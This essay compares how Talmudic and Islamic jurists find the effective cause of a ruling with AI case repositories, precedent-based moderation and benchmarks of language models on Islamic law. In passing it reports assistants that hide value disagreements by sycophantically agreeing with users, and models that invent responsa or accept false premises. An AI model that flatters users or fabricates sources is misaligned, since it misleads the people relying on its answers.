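In the Talmud (Eruvin 13b), the House of Hillel and the House of Shammai argue for three years, until a heavenly voice announces that both views are the words of the living God but that the law follows the House of Hillel. According to the Gemara, the House of Hillel earned this by being kind and humble, and by teaching its opponents' opinions as well as its own.

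The Ritva reports that French rabbis explained how both sides of a dispute can be right by saying that God showed Moses 49 reasons to forbid each thing and 49 to permit it, and left the decision to the sages of each generation. Rashi's more modest explanation is that a small change in circumstances can make one reason apply instead of the other. A losing opinion may then be the right answer to a slightly different case, which is a good reason to record the facts and reasons along with it.

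Jurists in both traditions needed decisions that people could act on, whatever they thought about truth. The rabbinic high court decided by majority. According to Mishnah Sanhedrin 11:2, a sage who lost the vote could go home and keep teaching his own view, but he was liable to punishment if he told people to act on it. When Joseph Karo (1488–1575) prepared the work behind his code of Jewish law, he generally followed whichever view at least two of Isaac Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher ben Yehiel shared, rather than trying to judge the great medieval authorities' arguments himself. Isserles added notes where the practice of northern and eastern European Jews differed.

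In Islamic law, a person without legal training follows a qualified mufti. A judge's decision settles a disputed case even for jurists who would have decided it differently. If a Hanafi judge upholds a marriage that Shafi'is consider invalid, a Shafi'i judge has to treat the couple as married, but he may still rule the other way in a similar case involving another couple.

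## Recording the effective cause in an AI case repository

Developers of AI assistants have a similar problem, because users disagree about values but an assistant still has to answer them. Many developers write general principles and train the assistant to follow them. The University of Washington team points out on its project website that a principle such as "be harmless" does not settle what a chatbot should do in an online therapy session. The team therefore proposed a *case repository*, a collection of scenarios with human verdicts that an AI system can use as precedents alongside the principles.

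### Building a repository

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe the original proposal in four steps, with requests for legal advice as their example:

1. They collected 33 seed cases, many of them from a legal-advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users explains that the company shows advertisements and sells user data, and asks what its legal strategy should be.
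2. They held six online workshops with 20 legal experts from the United States and Britain. The experts considered five kinds of reply: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice with facts, and a follow-up question. They then named the *key dimensions* of each case, meaning the facts that affect which reply is appropriate. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether children play its games and whether its advertisers also collect data.
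3. GPT-4, a language model, wrote new cases by varying one dimension at a time. In one version of the game case the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect data but keep it to themselves, and in a third they share it with the company.
4. Members of the public rate all five replies to each case. They use three five-point scales: how appropriate the reply is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also correct cases that make no sense.

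A complete entry consists of a case and a judgment of which kinds of reply suit it. Each rater gives fifteen scores per case without recording a reason for any of them.

Feng and colleagues regard case law as mainly a Western practice and want experts in non-Western legal systems to join later workshops. These experts would have plenty to contribute, since rabbis and muftis have collected answers to particular questions for centuries.

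### Precedents without reasons

Two members of the team also tested a way of deciding new cases from old ones. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes the method. Software first retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model then marks which of these are real precedents, and their most common verdict becomes the decision.

Chen and Zhang recruited 95 people from five groups. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove a comment. The other two groups, which had different experiences of online abuse, rated how toxic a post was. In four of the five groups, precedents led to more accurate decisions than written rules did. The difference was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people chose the precedents, and 20.8 to 32.9 when a version of GPT-4 did.

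A decision counted as accurate if it matched either what the community's moderators had done or the group's average rating. Moderators often apply standards that the written rules omit, which gave past decisions an advantage in this test. The results show that precedents convey a community's practice well, but the test did not measure whether that practice is sound.

The exception was a forum where people describe personal conflicts and ask who was in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suspect its cases are so detailed that a relevant precedent can still have the wrong verdict for a new one. When participants there were free to depart from the precedents they had chosen, they did 20 points better than with written rules. In the other four groups, the same freedom removed any clear advantage over the rules.

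To save work, participants marked only whether a case was a precedent, "not why it is so". They had to reject any case that differed from the new one in a critical respect, which required some idea of what was critical, but the method does not record that idea.

A past case's verdict alone can strongly affect a language model's decision. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a refund or claims policy, a borderline request and three nearly identical past cases. When they changed only the recorded verdicts from denial to approval, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved requests 41.7 percentage points more often. This happened even when the recorded verdicts were wrong.

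The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the verdicts hidden, the model approved a new request 26.2 percentage points less often when the past cases shown with it deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker by comparison.

A stored mistake can therefore spread to new decisions, and a reviewer who has only the facts and the verdict must decide the old case again to find the mistake. Yao and colleagues had a model decide the old cases again in a collection where a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. By their planned measure, this reduced the shift in new decisions by an estimated 31 to 50%, short of their goal of 70%. The remaining shift came from the checking model's own errors.

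*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed entry, used in a library for moderating posts on the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. Besides the post and its verdict, each entry contains a structured summary, a numerical representation for searching, a written rationale and a similarity threshold. The system retrieves the 16 cases most similar to a new post and counts a case's verdict only if the post's similarity to that case meets the case's threshold. If no case qualifies, a human reviewer decides.

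They tested the library on posts about antagonism between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four risk levels. Average precision (the share of posts assigned to a level that belong there) was 84.6%, and average recall (the share of a level's posts that the system assigns to it) was 83.9%. A policy change then altered the correct verdict for a fifth of the posts. After the team updated the library, precision was 82.9% and recall was 82.8%, while both figures for the closest competing method fell from about 79% to 66%.

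The thresholds limit which later posts each verdict applies to, but they are based on overall similarity, like the jurists' weakest kind of qiyas. A post can closely resemble an earlier one and still lack the feature that made the earlier one a violation. The written rationale might identify that feature, but the system keeps the rationale only for audits and does not use it in decisions.

### Which feature carried the verdict

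A repository that records only scenarios and verdicts does not show which feature of a scenario its verdict depended on. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, raises this objection to the method Feng and colleagues proposed in 2023. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so nobody can fully predict how a model will extend a set of precedents without knowing which similarities matter. In the 2023 method, experts decide which ones matter by choosing the dimensions. Caputo objects that their choice leaves out the views of groups not represented among the experts.

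*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes an "AI Court" to develop precedents. The public would choose principles such as fairness, a language model would write cases that apply them, and people would judge those cases and justify their answers. People could then challenge an AI system's decision by arguing that the precedent it cites was wrong or concerned a different situation. Muslim jurists and rabbis would recognise the second argument as an alleged difference or a refutation. That argument is hard to answer if nobody recorded the effective cause of the precedent's ruling.

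Caputo, who works from common-law precedent, also draws on the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people agree on a result without agreeing on the reason for it. Such agreements are valuable when a decision is urgent, but they can hide a disagreement about the next case. For example, all the Islamic schools agreed about the six goods in the hadith on unequal exchange but disagreed about apples and iron.

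The variations in Feng and colleagues' method can help find the cause. If raters prefer a different reply when only the advertisers' conduct changes, that conduct probably matters. This is the jurists' test of co-variation, and it has similar weaknesses. It can reveal only features that someone thought to vary, and varying them one at a time can miss a cause that is a combination of features.

The variation must also change nothing else. In the original, the owner of the game company asks a general question about legal strategy, but in all three of GPT-4's versions the owner asks specifically about privacy law, advertising rules and users' consent. If raters prefer a different reply for one of these versions, the narrower question could be the reason.

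The jurists could not ask the Prophet for a ruling on a seventh good, but the people who judge cases for a repository can usually judge another one. Chen and Zhang suggest writing new cases where a policy is ambiguous or where people often disagree. The dispute over the six goods suggests that new cases are also useful where everyone agrees on a verdict, since people may base the same verdict on different causes.

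### A fuller record

The legal methods suggest adding seven fields to each case and verdict. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in the AI papers.

| Field | What it would contain | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate causes | Each feature or combination that might explain the verdict | Key dimensions (Feng and colleagues) |
| Evidence | How well each candidate is supported | None |
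| Eliminated rivals | Rejected candidates, with the case that ruled out each one | None |
| Known exceptions | Cases that have the cause but a different verdict, and why | Exemption notes in the test data, which the system never sees (Lu and colleagues) |
| Permission to extend | Whether anyone may reason from this verdict, and how far | Similarity thresholds (Lu and colleagues) |
| Direct or inferred | Whether people judged this case or someone derived its verdict from another entry | Tracking which decisions depend on which precedents (Chen and Zhang) |
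| Dissent | Minority verdicts with their reasons | Written justifications (Caputo) |

The two fields with no equivalent and the idea of combining all seven in one entry are inferences from Islamic and Talmudic practice. None of these papers tests whether such a record improves decisions.

Evidence for a cause could have four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. The judges gave the feature as their reason, and changing it changed their verdict.
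2. Only one of those two things is true.
3. The feature fits a purpose that the community's other verdicts also serve.
4. The feature is merely present in the cases that received this verdict.

This order differs from the Islamic one, where a reason stated in a text is enough because it comes from God or the Prophet. An ordinary person may sincerely give a reason that did not produce the judgment, so a repository should check stated reasons against verdicts on new cases.

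Permission to extend a ruling to new cases matters most when a mistake would be serious. For example, a community might let an assistant infer when to add a warning to a reply, but not when to report a user to the police. The rabbis made a similar distinction when they refused to punish anyone on the basis of an inference.

The direct-or-inferred field would guard against the kind of drift that could lead a jurist to extend a rule about angry judges to a judge who has only missed breakfast. It would also help with corrections. Chen and Zhang propose that when a community overturns a precedent, the system should automatically re-examine the decisions that relied on it. Recording causes would also let staff search, after a change of policy, for every verdict that rests on the affected cause.

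The dissent field would keep information that is lost in an average. An average score of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone found a reply passable, or that half the raters gave it a 5 and the other half a 1. The raters' reasons would show whether they disagreed about values or had imagined different facts.

A full record takes time to write, which is why Chen and Zhang did not ask for reasons. A repository could reserve full records for cases that the system retrieves often, or those where wrongly extending the precedent would do the most harm.

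### An invented example: the sister's address

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant where his adult sister lives, saying he wants to send her a birthday card. The assistant can look up the address and knows he is her brother, but it doesn't know whether he might harm her. She has not said whether he may have it.

Two invented communities judge the case, and both decide that the assistant should not tell him. The cause is that she has not agreed in the first community, and that he might harm her in the second. A repository that stored only verdicts would contain two identical entries, and its builders might conclude that the two communities think alike.

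The table shows what each cause implies in new cases.

| New case | Has she agreed? | Might he harm her? | Consent community | Safety community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same request, but he is certainly harmless | No | No | Don't tell | Tell |
| He is certainly harmless and asks what she earns | No | No | Don't tell | Tell |
| She says he may have her address, although he has threatened her | Yes | Yes | Tell | Don't tell |
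| She says he may have her address, and he is certainly harmless | Yes | No | Tell | Tell |
| He has threatened her and asks which gym she uses | No | Yes | Don't tell | Don't tell |

The first three cases divide the communities. The best test is the case in which a harmless brother asks for the address, because it changes only one fact from the original. If the safety community would now give him the address but the consent community would still refuse, their earlier agreement rested on different causes.

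The case of the brother who has threatened his sister could easily mislead as a test, because the consent community might refuse to tell him on the separate ground that an assistant should not help people who make threats. Since a verdict can have more than one cause, this refusal would not show that consent was unimportant in the original case.

The safety community might also refuse to tell the harmless brother. In that case, perhaps danger was never the cause, or perhaps it is only the wisdom behind a simpler rule. An assistant can seldom tell who is dangerous, so the community may want it never to give out home addresses, much as Muslim jurists made the journey, not the hardship, the cause of the traveller's concession. The question about the sister's earnings would help to distinguish these possibilities, because the assistant could answer it under a rule about addresses but not under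 a rule about consent.

A yes from the safety community would show that her not having agreed is insufficient by itself, but the cause might still be the combination of danger and lack of agreement. If the community also refuses to tell the threatening brother, even though his sister has agreed, then danger alone is enough.

Suppose the judges answer all five questions as the table predicts. The two entries could then look like this:

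| Field | Consent community | Safety community |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Don't tell him | Don't tell him |
| Candidate causes | No agreement; danger; both together | No agreement; danger; both together |
| Best-supported cause | She has not agreed | He might harm her |
| Evidence | Judges gave this reason, and would tell him if she agreed | Judges gave this reason, and would tell him if he were harmless |
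| Eliminated rival | Danger, because they also refused a harmless brother | Lack of agreement, because they would tell a harmless brother |
| Known exception | Paramedics may have the address in an emergency | None so far |
| Permission to extend | To her other private information | To anything that could help him find her |
| Direct or inferred | Judged directly | Judged directly |
| Dissent | Some would tell him because close relatives have a right to know | Some would keep all home addresses private because an assistant can rarely judge danger |

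Suppose another harmless brother asks the assistant what his sister earns, and she has not said whether he may know. With these entries, the assistant should refuse in the consent community and answer in the safety community. If it had only the two original verdicts, it would have no reason to treat the communities differently and might refuse in both because the new request resembles the old one.

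## What programs and language models can do with these methods

A repository of causes needs a system that can apply them, and a system that could also find them would save people much work. Researchers have tried both with Islamic law. Some calculate causes from a table of rulings, and others ask language models about causes and analogies.

### Elimination as a calculation

*Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Ṣabr wa al-Taqsim* (Abdelwahab, 2026) turns elimination, the jurists' method of striking out candidate causes, into an algorithm. The algorithm starts from a table that lists every combination of the relevant facts in one area of law, with one school's ruling on each. Every fact is either present or absent, so five facts make 32 rows.

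His example is the Shafi'i rule on *tayammum*, dry ablution, in which a person prepares for prayer with clean dust instead of water. Two of the five facts are that the person is ritually impure and that the time for prayer has begun. If both are true, three facts and eight rows remain:

| Has water? | Has an excuse, such as illness? | Has suitable dust? | Dry ablution allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
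| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The algorithm has three steps:

1. **Find every rule.** A possible rule can require each fact to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities. The algorithm keeps those whose matching rows all have the same ruling. Here there are 16.
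2. **Remove the longer versions.** "No water and no dust" is redundant, because "no dust" already rules out dry ablution. Four rules remain. Dry ablution is allowed with dust and no water, or with dust and an excuse. It is not allowed without dust, or with water and no excuse.
3. **Separate conditions from causes.** Dust appears in both of the rules that allow dry ablution, so it is a condition. Lack of water and having an excuse each appear in only one, so they are two candidate causes.

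Engineers simplify electronic circuits with much the same calculation. It reliably removes irrelevant features. For example, if the table also recorded the colour of the dust, and the ruling never changed with it, the calculation would remove colour.

Abdelwahab leaves the jurist to decide whether a surviving feature is suitable. The jurist also has to step in when only one rule allows the act, because the third step then classifies everything in that rule as a condition and leaves no cause. In the usual textbook example, where a drink is unlawful if and only if it intoxicates, the algorithm labels intoxication a condition, and a jurist has to recognise it as the cause.

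### Why the table must be complete

Suppose nobody had yet ruled on the fourth row, a sick person who has both water and dust. The first two steps, applied to the other seven rows, produce two rules that conflict in this case. One is that nobody who has water may use dust, and the other is that anyone with an excuse and dust may use the dust. Both rules agree with all seven rulings.

A jurist would try to settle such a case by qiyas, but the algorithm cannot choose between the two rules. Matrix abduction, the model of Talmudic inference, was designed to fill such a blank in the table. Abdelwahab's proofs assume that the table is complete, so the problem does not arise. The program then states the existing law more briefly but does not extend it.

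The dispute over unequal exchange shows how much this assumption matters. Leaving gold and silver aside, suppose the table records whether a good is measured, eaten and stored. The four foods in the hadith have all three features, so they fill only one of the eight rows. A Hanafi would fill in the rest according to whether the good is measured, and a Shafi'i according to whether it is eaten. The algorithm would then identify measure as the cause from the first table and eating from the second, so each school would get back the cause it had used to fill in the rows. The exercise could still help scholars compare schools, as Abdelwahab suggests, by showing exactly where their rulings differ.

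Abdelwahab also assumes that an area of law is a *closed chapter*, meaning that a fixed list of concepts will cover every future case. If a case ever needs a new concept, the chapter was not closed and someone must rebuild the table. In *Al-Ghasali* (2026), he defends this assumption for worship on the grounds that revelation fixes the forms of prayer, fasting and pilgrimage, and jurists fit new circumstances such as space travel into existing categories.

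The list of categories may well be stable, but fitting a case into one of them is a legal judgement. Someone has to decide whether severe cold counts as an excuse before the program can run. Muslim jurists called this task verification, and they often disagreed about the result. The assumption that the categories are stable is most plausible for worship, but jurists could use analogy least there, since nobody knows the cause of many of its rules.

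### The Al-Ghasali system

Al-Ghasali turns the rules into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states, each corresponding to one row of the table. When the user reports that the water has run out, for example, the automaton moves to another row. When the user reports praying, the system checks the current row to see whether the prayer is valid.

One chapter's result can serve as a single fact in the next, which keeps the tables small. In Abdelwahab's example, separate tables for purification, prayer and pilgrimage need 56 rows in total, while a single table would need 1,024.

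A language model then puts the result into words, but it may use only facts from the session and neutral connecting phrases such as "because of". In the published example, these restrictions allow only one sentence, that the dry ablution is valid because of the absence of water and the presence of dust, so a fixed template would work equally well.

Abdelwahab proves that under these restrictions the explanation cannot contradict the automaton, but the automaton can still be wrong about the law. To show how the system handles the order of acts, he uses the example that Shafi'i law requires washing the right arm before the left. Shafi'i jurists only recommend this, although they do require washing the face before the arms. An automaton built from his example would classify a valid ablution as invalid, and the language model's explanation would repeat the error. He reports no test of the system's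 accuracy and no study of its users.

The system is part of a larger plan. Abdelwahab (2026) wants software to translate classical Arabic into logical rules. *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* lists a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" among the remaining challenges.

### Language models and the effective cause

Language models do not need anyone to fill in a table. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 718 questions in English. A specialist in Islamic law drew the material from 38 books by jurists of seven schools, written over some 1,200 years. The models had to answer without looking anything up, once with no examples in the prompt and once with a few sample questions and answers.

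GPT-5 with examples performed best overall, answering 67.65% correctly and hallucinating in 21.25% of its answers. These figures give equal weight to each of the 13 types of task, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. If each question counts equally, GPT-5 answered about 77% correctly. The hallucination rate includes every wrong answer, as well as any partly correct answer that contains invented material.

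Two of the tasks concern analogy directly. In one, the model must identify the effective cause of a ruling, and in the other it must apply a legal principle to new facts. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | Cause, no examples (of 63) | Cause, with examples (of 63) | Analogy, no examples (of 12) | Analogy, with examples (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 49 | 9 | 6 |
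| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 45 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 47 | 10 | 7 |
| Grok-4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42 | 42 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 | 48 | 5 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 34 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32 | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 22 | 4 | 6 |

The strongest models identified about four in five causes. Examples made little difference on average. The nine models together correctly identified 370 causes without examples and 364 with them, and their total on analogy rose from 53 to 54.

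The analogy scores are too uncertain to rank the models. With only twelve questions in a set, each question counts for more than eight percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fall from 83% to 58% is a difference of three answers. A model that answers such questions correctly 60% of the time on average could easily get anywhere from four to ten of the twelve right.

Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that examples barely help with Islamic law in general, and write that only two of the nine models improved overall by more than one point. Their results show that four did (GPT-5, Qwen3, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1), though the gains were still small, from about one to four points.

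All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### What the scoring leaves out

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, marked the answers by comparing each with a single reference answer. To check the marking, two experts in Islamic law independently scored 140 answers to the harder tasks without seeing o3's marks. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among the experts and o3 was 0.816. The marking therefore seems fairly consistent, but this does not show that the questions test legal reasoning.

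One benchmark question is why Hanafis generally forbid the sale of one debt for another. The two reasons in the reference answer are to prevent excessive uncertainty and to prevent unlawful gain from delay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed four, adding that nobody takes possession of anything and that the obligations are unstable, and received full marks. In a formal disputation, a questioner could have made the model identify which of the four was the cause and then looked for a counterexample. The benchmark tests neither skill, because it scores only the final answer.

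Grading against a single reference answer can also penalise good reasoning. Most questions name a book, which usually makes clear which school's view is expected, but a model that makes a sound case for a different cause still loses marks. Such questions partly test whether the model knows what a given author wrote.

Some questions include part of the answer. In a sample question on causes, the model is asked why a sale of "one of two garments" is invalid and told to connect the reason to *munaza'a*, dispute between the parties. In a sample question on analogy, the model is given the principle against selling what one does not own, then asked about a man who sells a car he plans to buy next week. It only has to recognise that he does not own the car yet, and verifying that a given principle applies is much easier than extracting the principle.

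A better test could use the jurists' own disagreements. The tester would give a model the six goods in the hadith and ask for several possible causes of the rule, then for a new good that distinguishes between them. Apples and iron would be good answers, and rice a poor one. The model would also have to defend its preferred cause against counterexamples.

### Exact texts and fixed rules

The models had more trouble when a question required exact knowledge of a text. One question asks for the conditions that Abu Hanifa set for *salam*, a sale with payment now and delivery later. The reference answer, which follows a handbook by al-Quduri (d. 1037), lists six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave two conditions not on that list: the goods must be available, and the contract must name the place of delivery. When given examples, GPT-5 averaged 54% on tasks like this one and 65% on the tasks that Elmahjub and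 colleagues considered hardest. The researchers suggest that a model can discuss general principles fluently without knowing the precise rules.

This is a serious weakness in a system that reasons from cases, because an analogy fails if the ruling on the base case is wrong. Some models also accepted false premises from the user, a mistake that would lose a disputant the debate. Of 51 questions with a false premise, such as one that attributes a Hanafi book to the Maliki school, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each challenged 47 when given examples. GPT-OSS-120B challenged only seven.

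Models do much better when the rules are fixed and the work is mostly arithmetic, and inheritance is the classic case. Abdelwahab points out that the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi put inheritance first among the uses of his book on algebra. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) tests seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about inheritance. OpenAI's o3 answered 93.4% correctly and Gemini 2.5 answered 90.6%, while four of the other five scored below 50%.

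Sometimes the heirs' fixed shares add up to more than the estate. Suppose a man leaves a wife, who is due 1/8, a father and a mother, who are due 1/6 each, and four daughters, who are due 2/3 together. The total is 27/24, so every share shrinks in proportion and the wife receives 3/27, or 1/9. The calculation takes care, but it doesn't require finding a cause, because each heir's legal category already determines the rule.

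Even here, the law can be disputed on a question that is given a single correct answer. One question is the case that the caliph Umar decided in two opposite ways. A woman leaves her husband, her mother, four full brothers and three maternal half-brothers, and the model has to give the half-brothers' share. Under Umar's first ruling it is a third of the estate, and under his second it is a seventh, because all seven brothers divide that third equally. ALLaM, an Arabic model, answered a sixth, which is wrong under both rulings.

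### What models may lack as jurists

*Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) compares language models with the traditional ranks of jurists, from the independent scholar who derives law from its sources to the follower who only applies his school's rulings. It places the models somewhere in between, as useful research assistants that cannot replace a jurist's judgement. The paper argues that models cannot tell decisive evidence from probable evidence unless a text states the difference, and that they cannot reconcile competing opinions.

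Their main argument is that a mufti has to consider context, including the questioner's intent, local custom and the likely effects of his ruling. They cite al-Nawawi, who followed al-Juwayni in holding that even an expert in legal theory may not issue fatwas without practical experience, because he might misunderstand the situation.

Omran and colleagues did not test any models. They made a qualitative comparison using legal literature and other researchers' evaluations, which is better evidence that models have not shown this ability than that they cannot do this. They cite IslamicLegalBench for weak performance in identifying causes, although this was one of the stronger tasks for the best models. A user can describe local customs to a model, and a mufti also depends partly on what people tell him, but a mufti who knows the community may notice what they have left out.

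Omran and colleagues also argue that models cannot take ethical responsibility for a ruling. Better scores would not answer this objection, because it is about who is accountable for the advice. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot avoids much of the problem by using only fatwas that scholars have already approved and referring other questions to a live scholar. The robot is a case repository and is not allowed to extend a ruling.

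### The gap on the Talmudic side

Neither benchmark includes questions on Jewish law, so neither is evidence that a language model can construct or refute a *kal va-chomer*, an a fortiori inference. The Talmud's argument about whether a wedding canopy can effect betrothal would make a good test, because the correct answer switches between "yes" and "undecided" with each new objection.

The passage is well known, so a model might have memorized it. A tester could replace the canopy, the money and the document with invented acts that have the same pattern of legal effects. These effects would still need to be clearly connected, as the stages of a marriage are.

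## Whether the methods work outside religious law

American legal theorists were borrowing from Jewish law long before anyone proposed a case repository. In *In Pursuit of the Counter-Text*, Stone (1993) objected that no secular theory of justice could readily do for American law what God does for Jewish law. Her objection concerns a whole legal system, and borrowing only a way of comparing cases requires much less. Still, several of the methods rely on beliefs about God or revelation that the builders of a repository cannot assume.

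### Verdicts from many people

A Muslim jurist who searches for the effective cause of a ruling assumes that the lawgiver had a reason for it and applied that reason consistently. The rabbis who compared a pit with fire assumed something similar. The feature that pits and fires share would mean little if unrelated people had imposed liability for each for unrelated reasons. This assumption may not hold for a repository, which pools verdicts from many people who may have no reason in common.

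The search for a ruling's cause requires rulings that someone made for reasons and fairly consistently. Belief in a single lawgiver is not quite the same requirement. Ibn Hazm held that belief and still denied that rulings have causes, while Maliki jurists drew analogies from the opinions of Malik and his students, who were human and often disagreed.

Pooled verdicts can lack this consistency even when every judge has it. In the earlier invented case of a man who asks an AI assistant for his sister's address, suppose three people vote. Ann votes to refuse whenever the sister has not agreed, Ben whenever the brother might harm her, and Carla whenever he wants a home address.

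| Request | Ann | Ben | Carla | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous brother wants her address; she has not agreed | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless brother wants her address; she has not agreed | Refuse | Tell | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dangerous brother wants her address; she has agreed | Tell | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dangerous brother asks which gym she uses; she has not agreed | Refuse | Refuse | Tell | Refuse |
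| Harmless brother asks which gym she uses; she has not agreed | Refuse | Tell | Tell | Tell |

The majority refuses whenever at least two of the three facts are present, although none of the voters holds that rule. Each of the middle three requests changes one fact from the top row, and the majority still refuses all three. Someone who varied only one fact at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that none of the facts matters.

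The remedy is to keep each person's verdicts separate, or at least each community's, and to search for a cause within each set. Ann's verdicts alone point clearly to the sister's lack of agreement as the cause. Abdelwahab likewise works with the rulings of one school at a time. The drawback is that each person has to judge several versions of a case.

The search will sometimes fail even within one community. Such a failure suggests that the members agree on the verdict but not on its basis, which makes the verdict a poor guide to new cases.

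Some would rather not bring such a disagreement into the open. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains that Cass Sunstein thinks the law has little need of general principles. In his account, judges treat decided cases as "fixed points" and extend them by small analogies, which lets people with incompatible values live under the same law. On this view, asking everyone for a cause could start a quarrel over a verdict they all accept. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that genuine conflicts of value should stay visible. It mainly discusses assistants that hide a disagreement by agreeing with the user.

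Sunstein's approach works well while new cases stay close to old ones, but when some of the possible causes are present in a new case and others are not, the assistant has to choose between them. A repository can list several causes for the same verdict, so nobody has to give up their own.

### Verdicts that people can take back

A Muslim jurist cannot answer a counterexample by saying that the Qur'an is wrong, but people who judge cases for a repository make mistakes and change their minds.

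This matters most for the inconsistency objection. Suppose one verdict in ten is a mistake, and someone tests a correct cause against twenty cases in which it is present. There is an 88% chance that at least one mistaken verdict will seem to refute it. Anyone who held the strict view, that a single exception defeats a cause, would therefore reject most correct causes. The builders would have to check the counterexample before giving up the cause.

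But someone attached to a cause could then dismiss every verdict that conflicts with it as a mistake, much as a disputant could call every counterexample an exception. One safeguard is to have other people judge the case again without telling them which verdict would fit the cause. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of mutual adjustment between principles and particular judgments *reflective equilibrium*.

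Many of the methods never needed revealed base cases. In a formal disputation, the ruling on the base case only had to rest on evidence that both sides accepted. The rabbis of the Gemara reasoned constantly from rulings that human sages had made in the Mishnah, and Maimonides held that a later high court could overturn a law that an earlier one had inferred. A repository's verdicts resemble these human rulings more than they resemble verses of scripture.

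Other arguments depend on a fixed and deliberate text. The Malikis reasoned from the number of foods in the hadith on unequal exchange, and Ravina reasoned from words that the Torah could have left out. A repository of cases from an internet forum contains whatever people happened to post, so the number and wording of the cases don't support such inferences.

Civil-law systems offer an intermediate arrangement, *jurisprudence constante*, under which decisions gain force after a long series of similar ones. Caputo mentions it, though his own account covers only common-law precedent. In a repository, one panel's verdict could stay provisional until other panels had reached it independently. That would protect against chance errors but not against a prejudice that all the panels share.

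### Who may reason from a case

Both traditions left analogy to trained scholars. Omran and colleagues list the requirements for an independent Muslim jurist, which include Arabic, the study of the Qur'an and hadith, the conditions of analogy, knowledge of society, moral integrity and an awareness of one's own competence. An AI system that extends precedents would do part of this jurist's work.

Religious authorities have mostly welcomed AI as a research tool and rejected it as a source of rulings. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) declares AI lawful by default under six conditions, including a lawful purpose, transparency and the protection of information. It does not address fatwas. That August, a conference of fatwa authorities in Egypt, with delegations from more than 80 countries, did address them. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta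 (2025) reports in *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* that the delegates called for software that helps scholars find sources and derive rulings, with specialists leading the reasoning, and for campaigns to warn the public about unreviewed AI answers.

In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, explains why he does not count an AI answer as a fatwa. A mufti has to understand the person asking, and a question about marriage may call for reconciliation before any ruling. A system that has only the typed words may "rely upon an inappropriate analogy" or mix opinions from different contexts. It also lacks a mufti's religious accountability.

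Rabbis have raised the same points. Chaim Hillel Raskin, in *AI Paskening Halacha*, writes that a ruling depends partly on the questioner's circumstances and level of observance. For this reason, rabbis were already reluctant to answer some questions by phone or text.

Aharon Harel, who heads an Israeli yeshiva, uses AI almost every day. Amar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* that it has sent him to responsa that do not exist. Harel lets it locate sources if a scholar then checks the books, but he would not let it choose between authorities. AI gave him a useful first direction on one question that Joseph Karo's code does not discuss. He then studied the earlier and later authorities himself and consulted another rabbi. He would still object to an AI that made no mistakes, because it would have no reverence for Heaven and no fear of misleading anyone.

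Michael Abraham, who co-developed the matrix model, disagrees. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*, written soon after ChatGPT came out, he argues that rabbis today have no formal authority, and that people rely on them because they are experts and probably right. He argues that people could rely on a machine for the same reason. He suggests having a machine rule on various cases and letting rabbinic authorities evaluate the results.

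Abraham was answering Rabbi Yaakov Ariel, who held that only human thought can decide halakha. Ariel cited Menashe Klein's view that it is better to have a Torah scroll checked by a person who errs than by a computer that does not. Others objected that a ruling has to suit the individual. Abraham replied that a rabbi should set out the options and their drawbacks and let the questioner choose. He expected creative analogies to be much harder for AI than deductions, though.

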